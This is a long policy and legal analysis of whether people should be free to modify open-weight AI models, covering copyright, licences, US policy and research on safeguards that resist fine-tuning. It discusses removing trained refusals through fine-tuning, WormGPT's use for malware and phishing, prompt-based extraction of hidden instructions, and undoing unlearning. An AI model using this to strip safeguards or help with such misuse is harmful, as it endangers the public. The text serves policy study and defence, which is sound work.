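Slater also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that people can seldom judge a model's safety without knowing how and where someone will use it. Their first example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing.

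They make the same point about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For most misuse, they want the main defences outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work equally well against phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

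Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse in general also applies to the right to modify. If trained refusals are poor at separating good uses from bad ones, removing them harms the public less than it seems to, and a ban on removing them would burden many harmless users.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Amodei's fear that a model could guide an untrained person through months of laboratory work supports this reply. Someone who asks for help at every step of a long project reveals far more about their purpose than someone who asks for one email. If the model runs on that person's own computer, no company can read the conversation, and the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard that can respond to it. The argument from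 missing context, though strong for emails, is therefore much weaker for long projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the marginal risk of an open release, which is the danger it adds beyond existing models and tools. In earlier work with other researchers, they found this risk low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images of people who had not consented. The finding about software flaws may no longer hold, because AI models have become much better at hacking since 2024. The method still suits a general right with exceptions, because it can justify limiting one use without limiting all of them.

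### Governing one component at a time

A rule on modified models does not have to apply to the weights. Nobel and colleagues want policymakers to consider separately each of the eight components they identify, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to each user's request) and operational controls such as content filters. Openness affects each component differently. Publishing documentation helps outsiders find faults, while a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over them.

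According to the article, treating openness as all or nothing has made prohibition a realistic option for AI. Open-source software never came close to being prohibited. Governments tried to restrict only narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption.

The choice of which component to regulate could affect who remains free to modify a model. For example, criminals used WormGPT, which was built on the older open-weight model GPT-J, to write malware and phishing emails. Lawmakers could restrict GPT-J itself, the modified weights, or the business of supplying a tool for crime. A rule against the business would leave GPT-J's other users free to fine-tune it. Lawmakers could also require anyone who publishes a modified model to describe its training data and tests, without limiting the changes themselves. Both rules are inferences from the article, which offers a research agenda rather than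 particular laws.

The paper also cautions that components affect one another. If a government tightened access to computing power, for instance, a hospital could keep its legal right to modify Gemma but lose the means to do so.

### The 2024 federal report and what followed

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies the US government could adopt toward open-weight models: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence, act on what it finds, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

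NTIA's main reason was uncertainty. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes it as writing that, even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA thus favored leaving people free while the evidence was thin, as a right with exceptions would. But its advice was about publishing weights, and it did not propose a legal right to modify them.

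Federal policy has since preserved that freedom and has applied less scrutiny to open models than to closed ones. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, as Scientific American reported. In August the administration told AI companies that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). American open-weight models are exempt, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the government might review one later if its abilities advanced sharply.

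According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not check exactly which models it covers. The exemption leaves a gap in the monitoring that NTIA recommended. Officials can download and test an open model after its release, like anyone else, but by then the results cannot affect whether the developer publishes it.

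Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by October either, although *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). These policies concern testing, purchasing and access, and do not govern how a private person may change weights they have already downloaded.

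### The router exemption, rewritten for weights

The router exemption, which the Software Freedom Conservancy (2021) sought for projects such as OpenWrt, is a useful test of how much device law could carry over to open-weight models. The redraft below adapts the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*. It is an illustration that no source cited here proposes.

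Since ordinary open weights have no lock to break, the redraft has to begin by granting a permission.

The redraft keeps the original's phrase "lawfully obtained" but applies it to the weights instead of the applications that an owner wants to run on the router. It would include anyone who downloads Gemma from Google's public release, and exclude someone who stole a closed model from its developer's servers. Some cases would be harder. For example, Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, so a very large company might not hold a public file lawfully. The redraft omits the original's condition that the person lawfully own the router, because ownership of downloaded weights is disputed.

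The purpose limit in the router exemption loses its meaning when applied to AI models. It covers a router's owner only if they break the lock for the "sole purpose" of making applications work with the programs already on the router. Fine-tuning changes what a program does and need not connect it to another one. The word "sole" would also cause trouble, since a hospital may train a model both to make it more accurate and to avoid paying for a hosted one. The vehicle exemption is a better template because it permits "lawful modification" of a vehicle's functions.

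The ban on gaining unauthorised access to other copyrighted works carries over only partly to open-weight models. On a router, it prevents people from using the exemption to reach protected films or games. Someone who has a model's weights already has the whole file, with nothing more to unlock. But they might fine-tune the model to reproduce a novel or a patient's record that it memorised in training. The redraft therefore forbids extracting such material instead of banning access to other works.

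The router exemption does not protect people who distribute tools, which fall under a separate ban. In 2000 a federal court used that ban to stop a developer from publishing a program that defeated DVD encryption, as Nobel and colleagues recount. The ban does not cover ordinary fine-tuning software, which does not bypass a digital lock. But if a legislature created a similar ban for AI, a right to modify would help only people who could write their own training software. The redraft protects tools explicitly. It treats a LoRA correction file as modified weights, not as a tool, because anyone who adds the file to the original model gets the modified one.

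Of two neighbouring exemptions, the one for vehicles expressly provides no defence under other laws, and the redraft copies that limit. The exemption for consumer devices requires people who repair a games console's disc drive to restore any locks they disabled. The redraft leaves out a similar duty to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning, which would be harder to meet because the modifier would have to train the model again and test whether the refusals had returned.

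The result has five clauses:

1. A person who has lawfully obtained a copy of openly released weights may modify it and run the result for any lawful purpose.
2. This permission does not cover modification to extract copyrighted works or personal records from the weights without authority.
3. Anyone may make and share tools and instructions for modifying weights.
4. Anyone who may lawfully share the original weights may also publish a modified version or a correction file, unless a safety exception applies.
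5. This permission is not a defence under other laws.

### Three ways to define an exception

Clause 4 does not define the safety exception, and lawmakers might want one that also limits the private modification in clause 1. They could base the exception on what a model can do, why someone modifies it, or what the modifier distributes afterwards.

A capability exception would remove the right to modify models that score above a set level on tests of, for example, help with biological weapons. Testers can measure a model's abilities before anyone is harmed, without guessing at a modifier's motives. But the exception works badly for sexual deepfakes, because someone can train a fairly ordinary image model on photographs of a real person to produce nude pictures of them. A threshold meant for weapons would not cover that model, and one low enough to cover it would also cover most image models.

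Lawmakers could instead exclude harmful purposes. The Copyright Office's exemption for security research does this by covering only good-faith work on security flaws. It also sets conditions that a court can check, including that researchers work in an environment designed to avoid harm. But if a marketing company and a fraudster each trained the same model on the same persuasive emails, the two modified models could be identical, and nothing in the weights would show which owner planned to attach malware. An investigator would need other evidence of intent, which might appear only after the fraud.

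An exception based on distribution would restrict what people publish but leave private modification alone. One of the video-game exemptions already does this by letting a library modify an abandoned game to keep it playable, but not distribute the game outside its premises. Publication is easier to observe than private training, and hosting sites can remove dangerous versions. However, this approach would not stop someone who removes a model's refusals at home, uses it to plan an attack and never shares the model.

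Restricting distribution is the best starting point for most dangers. A rule against publishing models trained to make sexual deepfakes would target a specific act and leave the hospital's private copy alone, so it would do well on the tests of conduct and narrow class. It should not cover all modified weights, because one hospital may want to give another its fracture model. The danger from the lone attacker requires a capability test before the developer releases the weights, since that person would ignore a later ban on modification. Purpose is most useful in criminal law, where prosecutors can use messages, payments and other evidence to prove intent.

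### Objections from both sides

Purpose limits do not stop malicious users, as supporters of stricter rules can object, because fraudsters will not announce their plans and nobody will see them train the model. The limits still give prosecutors a charge and hosting companies a reason to close an account. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This monitoring could catch people who run modified models on rented servers, but not those who use their own machines.

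Punishment may be enough for fraud, where courts can jail offenders and order them to repay victims, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people. Someone who holds the third position should therefore accept mandatory testing before release for models that could make such an attack possible. Their view on release would then be close to Amodei's, but people would still be free to modify the models that pass.

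Supporters of open weights have the opposite worry, that capability limits will grow to cover ordinary models, especially if the limits are based on size or training cost. Narayanan and Kapoor called the popular threshold of 10²⁶ training operations rather arbitrary, and Harris's thresholds would already cover the Emory team's model. As training becomes cheaper, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, whether or not their models are dangerous.

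Lawmakers can reduce this risk by basing each limit on a named danger instead of a model's number of weights or operations. A limit on models that can guide someone through making a biological weapon should still apply if such models become common, because they would be just as dangerous. Lawmakers could also reverse the burden in section 1201 by making each limit expire after three years unless the government shows that it is still needed.

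Reviewing marginal risk at each renewal could remove limits that no longer prevent harm, but it could also remove useful ones too early. If a foreign developer published a model that could guide a biological attack, the next such model might seem to add little danger, and the limit would lapse just as the threat became real. Reviewers would have to ask whether the limit still kept dangerous models from some people who would otherwise use them, as well as whether a copy was available somewhere.

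## Whether a person who downloads weights owns anything

The ownership argument for the device right rests on the sale of an object, such as a router. The buyer owns the router's memory chip, but the maker usually keeps the copyright in the firmware stored on it and supplies the copy under a licence. Under section 117(a) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a copy of a program may adapt it if that is an essential step in using it on a machine. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), a federal appeals court let a company fix and extend programs that a former consultant had written for it, because the company owned its copies. A mere licensee has no such right. Another appeals court held in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the developer's terms call the deal a licence, significantly restrict transfer of the copy and put notable limits on its use. A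 maker can therefore sell the router without selling the copy of the firmware if it drafts its terms carefully.

People who download weights own the disk that stores the file, but they usually have not bought the file itself. The ownership argument is therefore strongest for the device. For the weights, a better question is whether the developer owns anything that would let it object to modifications.

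In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that a developer's terms of use can control what people do with a model. They compare the developer to a dictionary's publisher, who cannot tell readers how to use the words they look up.

### Whether copyright covers weights

American copyright protects only what a human author creates. In 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the Copyright Office required a person to have had "creative control" over a work's expression, and compared someone who types a prompt to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer is at least as remote from its model's weights as a prompter is from the output. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets each of the billions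 of numbers.

They also argue that weights are functional because weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright does not cover a procedure, system or method of operation, however someone writes it down.

Ordinary software seems to be a counterexample. A compiled program is also a string of numbers that people cannot easily read, and American courts have protected such programs since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from human-written text. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* is more open to the developer's case on authorship. It suggests that high-level control of training might be enough for authorship, even though the results are often unpredictable, but it treats the functional objection as harder to overcome.

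A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights embody that selection. American law protects a compilation only if the selection is creative, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the internet and filtering it automatically would qualify. A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and claim copyright in that text. But it would then be conceding that models store copies of their training data, as authors suing AI companies allege. The software that runs a model is more likely to be protected, but a modifier can usually switch to another program that reads the same weights.

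The question is still open. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright covers generative models, and Henderson and Lemley say that weights are probably unprotected in most cases. The answer may differ in the EU, which gives people who invest substantially in a database a separate right that has no equivalent in the United States.

### What current licences permit

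Developers attach licences to their weights whether or not they hold a copyright in them. According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, these licences typically permit modification but may add duties well beyond giving credit. IntuitionLabs (2026) counted eight major suppliers of open-weight language models in September 2026 and found that no two model families had identical licences.

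Four model families show the range of licences. According to The Decoder, the Chinese company DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models under the MIT licence, a short permissive text that programmers have used for decades. Moonshot uses a modified MIT licence for Kimi, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers the newest Llama model listed on Meta's site in August 2026. Stability AI's terms for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image model, date from July 2024.

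| Model | Words on modification | Main duties | Limits on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Permits people to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute" | Pass on the copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Kimi | Same permission as MIT | Same as MIT; in the K2 version, very large commercial products must also display the model's name | None in the K2 version |
| Llama 4 | Permits people to "create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model | Pass on the licence; begin a published model's name with "Llama" | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy |
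| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Forbids use to "create or improve any foundational generative AI model", except Stability's own models and their derivatives | Follow Stability's terms | No rival foundation models |

Someone could remove DeepSeek V4's refusals and publish the result without breaching its MIT licence. But the terms can depend on where a person gets the model. NVIDIA offers a hosted version of V4 under its own model agreement and lists the MIT licence only as additional information.

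The licences could also affect who owns a copy. If a court treated weights as a program, people who download V4 would have a good claim to own their copies under *Vernor*, because the MIT licence restricts neither transfer nor use. Llama 4 is harder to classify because Meta limits its use but lets people pass copies on. No court appears to have applied *Vernor* to weights, so this is an inference.

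Meta's permission is broad but conditional. Developers may fine-tune Llama for languages it does not officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the use policy. If they breach either, Meta may end the agreement, and they must then "delete and cease use of" the model. A router's maker has no comparable power to make a buyer destroy the router.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies individuals who live in the EU, and companies based there, the licence's rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a company based in Berlin has no permission from Meta to modify them for any purpose, although it may use a product someone else built with them.

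The policy for Llama 3.2, an earlier version, directly concerns removing refusals, since it forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Henderson and Lemley object that the policy has no exception for good-faith research. The ban covers only intentional acts, so it does not apply to a hospital whose training weakens a model's refusals by accident.

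Other terms could stop useful work. An early Stable Diffusion licence, from the OpenRAIL family of licences that attach responsible-use rules to models, forbids using the model for "medical advice and medical results interpretation". If Gemma had carried this term, the Toronto hospital's fracture program might have breached the licence, however accurate it was. Meta's policy for Llama 2 was narrower, banning only the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of medicine.

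Custom licences also create uncertainty. According to the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, the Open Source Initiative does not recognise Llama 4's licence as open. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear terms create a legal risk that real open-source licences do not. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence designed for models, to address such problems.

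### What a licence can do with copyright, and without it

If copyright covers weights, the hospital needs the developer's permission to fine-tune Gemma unless an exception such as fair use applies. Copyright would also bind people who never agreed to a licence, so someone who downloads Llama from a site that omits the licence could still infringe Meta's copyright by modifying the model.

Even then, a developer could not enforce every term through copyright. American courts distinguish a condition, which limits the copyright permission itself, from a covenant, which is only a contractual promise. A condition must concern something that copyright reserves to its holder, such as copying or adapting the work. A ban on removing safety measures could be a condition, because it limits how people change the model, while a ban on using the model for fraud looks more like a covenant.

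If copyright does not cover weights, the developer depends mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official source must first click to accept the licence, and courts generally enforce such agreements. Meta's licence also purports to bind anyone who merely uses the model. That is less likely to work, because the Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that a company posts on a website without asking visitors to agree.

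Many people get models from someone other than the developer. Henderson and Lemley observe that users regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. A study of a major model-sharing site, described in a 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, found that more than 90% of model pages lacked the licence text and required notices. Meta requires anyone who passes on Llama to include the licence. If someone leaves it out, Meta may have a claim against that person, but probably not against a stranger who downloads the copy and modifies it.

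Even people who clicked "accept" may have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and it can do so even where the material itself has no copyright protection. This is called preemption, and courts disagree about how far it reaches into contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms that came with a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties and so differs from copyright.
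- In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics site, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim amounted to control over copying.
- In 2024 a federal judge in California stopped the social network X from using its terms against Bright Data, which had collected public posts. The judge thought X was trying to create a private copyright system.

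Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most vulnerable to preemption. They think specific bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive because those bans have less to do with copying. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than the developer's control of its model.

Under this analysis, a ban on modification is among the easiest terms to enforce if copyright protects the weights. If it does not, the ban is among the most vulnerable terms, because it gives the developer the control over altered versions that copyright would have provided. The enforceability of a ban on removing refusals is especially hard to predict, because the ban restricts modification but is meant to prevent harm.

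If copyright did not cover weights, people who modify them would also have weaker claims to their own versions. Under Meta's licence, people own the modifications they make to Llama 4, as between themselves and Meta. But Meta cannot give them a copyright that the law does not recognise. If a hospital published its fine-tuned weights, it might be unable to stop a company from copying and selling them. It could rely on trade-secret law instead, but only while it kept the weights private.

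### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

Researchers who sought an exemption from section 1201 in the 2024 cycle wanted to test AI systems for bias, harmful answers and other failures. They feared legal action if they bypassed a system's restrictions. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but it recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

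Nearly all the evidence concerned hosted services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator. The companies that run them can close a researcher's account regardless of what section 1201 permits. Midjourney repeatedly banned one researcher who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened new accounts and finished the project, and the Office found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201.

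The Office also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Opening a new account with valid details does not break a password system, and waiting between requests complies with a rate limit. Trained refusals do not control access in the way the statute requires, because users need no key or code to get an answer, and many ordinary prompts succeed. The Office also pointed to evidence that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, which made refusals unlikely to count as an effective access control.

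NTIA agreed with most of this but supported the exemption. It thought a prompt that extracts a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention. The Office replied that researchers had given no specific example of work they had abandoned because of section 1201. It also feared that an unnecessary exemption would imply that people it didn't cover were breaking the law.

Henderson and Lemley read the decision as finding that fine-tuning a model past its safeguards is not circumvention. The Office was more cautious because it was judging a limited record about hosted services, but its reasoning applies even more clearly to ordinary open weights. A person who has downloaded Gemma already has every number in the file and no account for Google to close. The Office cited a paper explaining that independent researchers concentrate on Meta's open models partly for this reason. The refusal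 therefore did little harm to people who modify open weights, and its reasoning helps them.

### Encrypted models on a device

Section 1201 fits an encrypted model inside a phone or another device much more closely. Apple, for example, lets app developers encrypt the models they include in iPhone apps. The statute's definition of circumvention includes "to decrypt an encrypted work", and a decryption key is clearly information that someone must supply to gain access. Someone who decrypted a model to fine-tune it could therefore be circumventing an access control, even on a phone they owned.

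The Copyright Office did not decide this case. The researchers' proposed wording was broad enough to cover phones and televisions, but they gave no evidence about models on such devices, so the Office analyzed only hosted services. A future petitioner could try again with evidence that encryption prevents a lawful repair or adaptation.

The copyright dispute matters here too, because section 1201 protects locks only on copyrighted works. If weights have no copyright and the encryption covers nothing else, decrypting them may be lawful. But a device maker may use one lock for both the weights and the ordinary software around them, and that software is probably copyrighted. The smartphone exemption would be a doubtful defence for retraining a built-in model, which neither makes an application work with the phone's programs nor removes software.

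This is awkward for the ownership argument. A phone's buyer has a better claim to own the hardware that holds the model than a person who downloads weights has to own the file. Yet the buyer may have less freedom to change the model, because the downloaded file has no lock.

### Whether a safety term resembles a manufacturer's lock

A ban on removing refusals resembles a manufacturer's lock in that a company chooses the restriction and everyone else must accept it or go without. The company may choose for its own benefit. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model to improve rival language models, a ban it dropped with Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures separate good uses of AI from bad ones, because legislation is open to public oversight. They concede that private terms can prohibit some harms that American legislatures cannot, such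 as certain hate speech that the First Amendment protects.

A lock blocks safe and dangerous firmware alike, whether or not the owner has agreed to anything. A licence term can forbid a particular harmful act and leave other modifications alone, so a carefully written one could do better than a lock on the test of conduct. But it cannot physically stop anyone from training a model, so it would be much worse at stopping people who intend to break it.

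Developers have rarely gone to court. After its first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted it, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to dispute the requests. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, even though people had openly modified image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such pictures, but under California's law against unfair business practices, not under a model's licence.

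More recent disputes have concerned credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a feature built on Kimi K2.5 without naming the model. Days later, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file. Neither complaint was about modifying the weights, which both licences allow.

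Unenforced terms can still change behaviour. A company may obey a doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have used their terms to threaten researchers. A hospital's lawyers might reject a harmless project because of a broad medical clause, but the clause won't stop a fraudster who ignores the licence. For that reason, Henderson and Lemley warn lawmakers against relying on licences to prevent misuse, as California does when it requires developers to protect AI-content labels through their contracts.

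## How much danger modification adds

The case for restricting modification depends on how much more harm a modified model could do than the released version. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, sometimes without the modifier intending it. This adds little danger if the model has no dangerous capabilities, or if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, such as by downloading a different model.

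### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The earliest approach to building a durable safeguard starts with a finished model. The developer simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights until that retraining achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues published such a method in 2024. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later studies found the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. It also reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights) could consistently undo the methods then available. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think that training a finished model seldom changes its knowledge deeply enough to prevent that knowledge from being recovered.

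O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Before training, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons. The strict filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the last. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

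The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The team also tested them on biology questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. The models did no better than chance when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled a post-training safeguard that the team tested for comparison.

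These models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions as a chatbot does. Also, 10,000 steps is not very much retraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can afford a hundred steps can probably afford thousands, and they expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The documents and questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000 to prepare. A filtered model could also answer the questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could provide some of the missing knowledge. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with look-up.

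Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but can be abusive without them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would probably do little against phishing emails, which require no rare knowledge.

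The effect of filtering can also depend on a model's size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

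Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text a modifier would need before the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with about a billion weights, this took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, suppression only tripled the amount. Filtering alone was no harder to undo in the larger model, so the gain from size came from suppression.

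Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was first trained on, and far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The two studies also measure different abilities, and a model may predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them. A claim that a safeguard is "20 times" stronger therefore means little unless the reader knows the starting point and the test.

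### Removable modules

Filtering gives every user the same reduced model, unless the developer pays to train several. Researchers at the technology company AE Studio and at Anthropic have studied a cheaper way to produce different versions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, beside a large shared core. The layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

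h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module are both active. Every training step on those papers updates the module, but in the main experiment only about half of these steps also updated the core. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete that knowledge by removing the module.

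The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced five versions of the model, the core alone and the core paired with each module, whereas filtering would have needed five runs.

Roland and colleagues score each version by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the version predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a preliminary trial on children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Scores on deleted topics stay well above zero because much of predicting a text is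 predicting ordinary grammar and vocabulary.

The modules had a clearer advantage when half of the training documents had no subject label. The modular model then scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. A filter leaves unlabelled virology papers in the training data, but the modular model appears to store much of what it learns from them in the virology module.

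The researchers tested models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the separation widened as models grew. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the trend continues in the far larger models that companies sell, or how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their retraining test used about half a million tokens, which represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect an attacker with more to recover some of the dangerous knowledge. Where a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible.

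For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. Amodei cited this research in his July statement for Anthropic as a promising way to make open models safer. A developer whose model is already trained would need another method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new components to such a model, moving hazardous knowledge into them and removing them before release. A light round of post-training unlearning then targets the hazardous knowledge that remains. Such unlearning has held up poorly against fine-tuning elsewhere, so the result probably depends on how little knowledge is left to unlearn.

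### What the safeguards cost a legitimate modifier

The Toronto hospital would lose almost nothing if Google left weapons-related virology out of Gemma, because its model only has to recognise fractures in scan reports. The hospital might even benefit, because if ordinary fine-tuning cannot restore the missing knowledge, it does not have to worry that its own training has made the model dangerous.

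Removing a subject from a model also makes the model less useful to people who work in related fields. Suppressing medicine in Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight model also made it worse at biology, somewhat more than filtering alone did. Its general knowledge declined much less. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about one document in twelve, and most of those documents cannot have been about weapons. A laboratory that wanted to adapt the filtered model for vaccine research would have to supply the missing knowledge itself, the same obstacle an attacker would face.

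Such a laboratory could give the model papers to read instead of retraining it. That would work with a filtered model, but not if the developer had also applied circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics. In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, circuit breaking made the models worse at using biology passages that a user supplied.

The laboratory could also ask the developer for a fuller version. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, although this would still be expensive for an adversary. With a modular model, the developer would only have to leave the virology module in place. But the laboratory would need the developer's approval, much as the owner of a locked phone needs the manufacturer's key. The developer could refuse, charge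 a fee or take months to decide.

A model that resisted all retraining would be far more restrictive. It would resemble a phone with a locked bootloader, though this comparison is an inference, because none of these studies tries to build such a model or compares its safeguard with a device lock. If Gemma had been such a model, the Toronto team would have been left with the original version and its many false alarms. Of the five tests for safety exceptions, this safeguard would fail those on conduct and narrow class, because it would block both a fracture detector and a weapons assistant.

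A model that lacks one body of knowledge is more like a router sold without the hardware for one radio band. Nothing checks or rejects the owner's changes, so they can install any firmware and can add the missing part if they find one and know how to fit it. The comparison supports filtering training data only if the filter is narrow, since a router with no radio at all would also be safe but couldn't provide Wi-Fi.

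### Measuring what a release adds

A safeguard that protects knowledge anyone can find in a library has a cost and little benefit. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for measuring a release's marginal risk. One of their worked examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst specifies who would do what, and with which resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
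2. **Establish the existing risk.** People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with earlier technology.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise can then use it. This had already harmed real people.
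5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Nobody can withdraw models that run on a laptop, but authorities and websites can act against the distribution of versions tailored to this purpose.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards in future models would not stop people from using the old ones.

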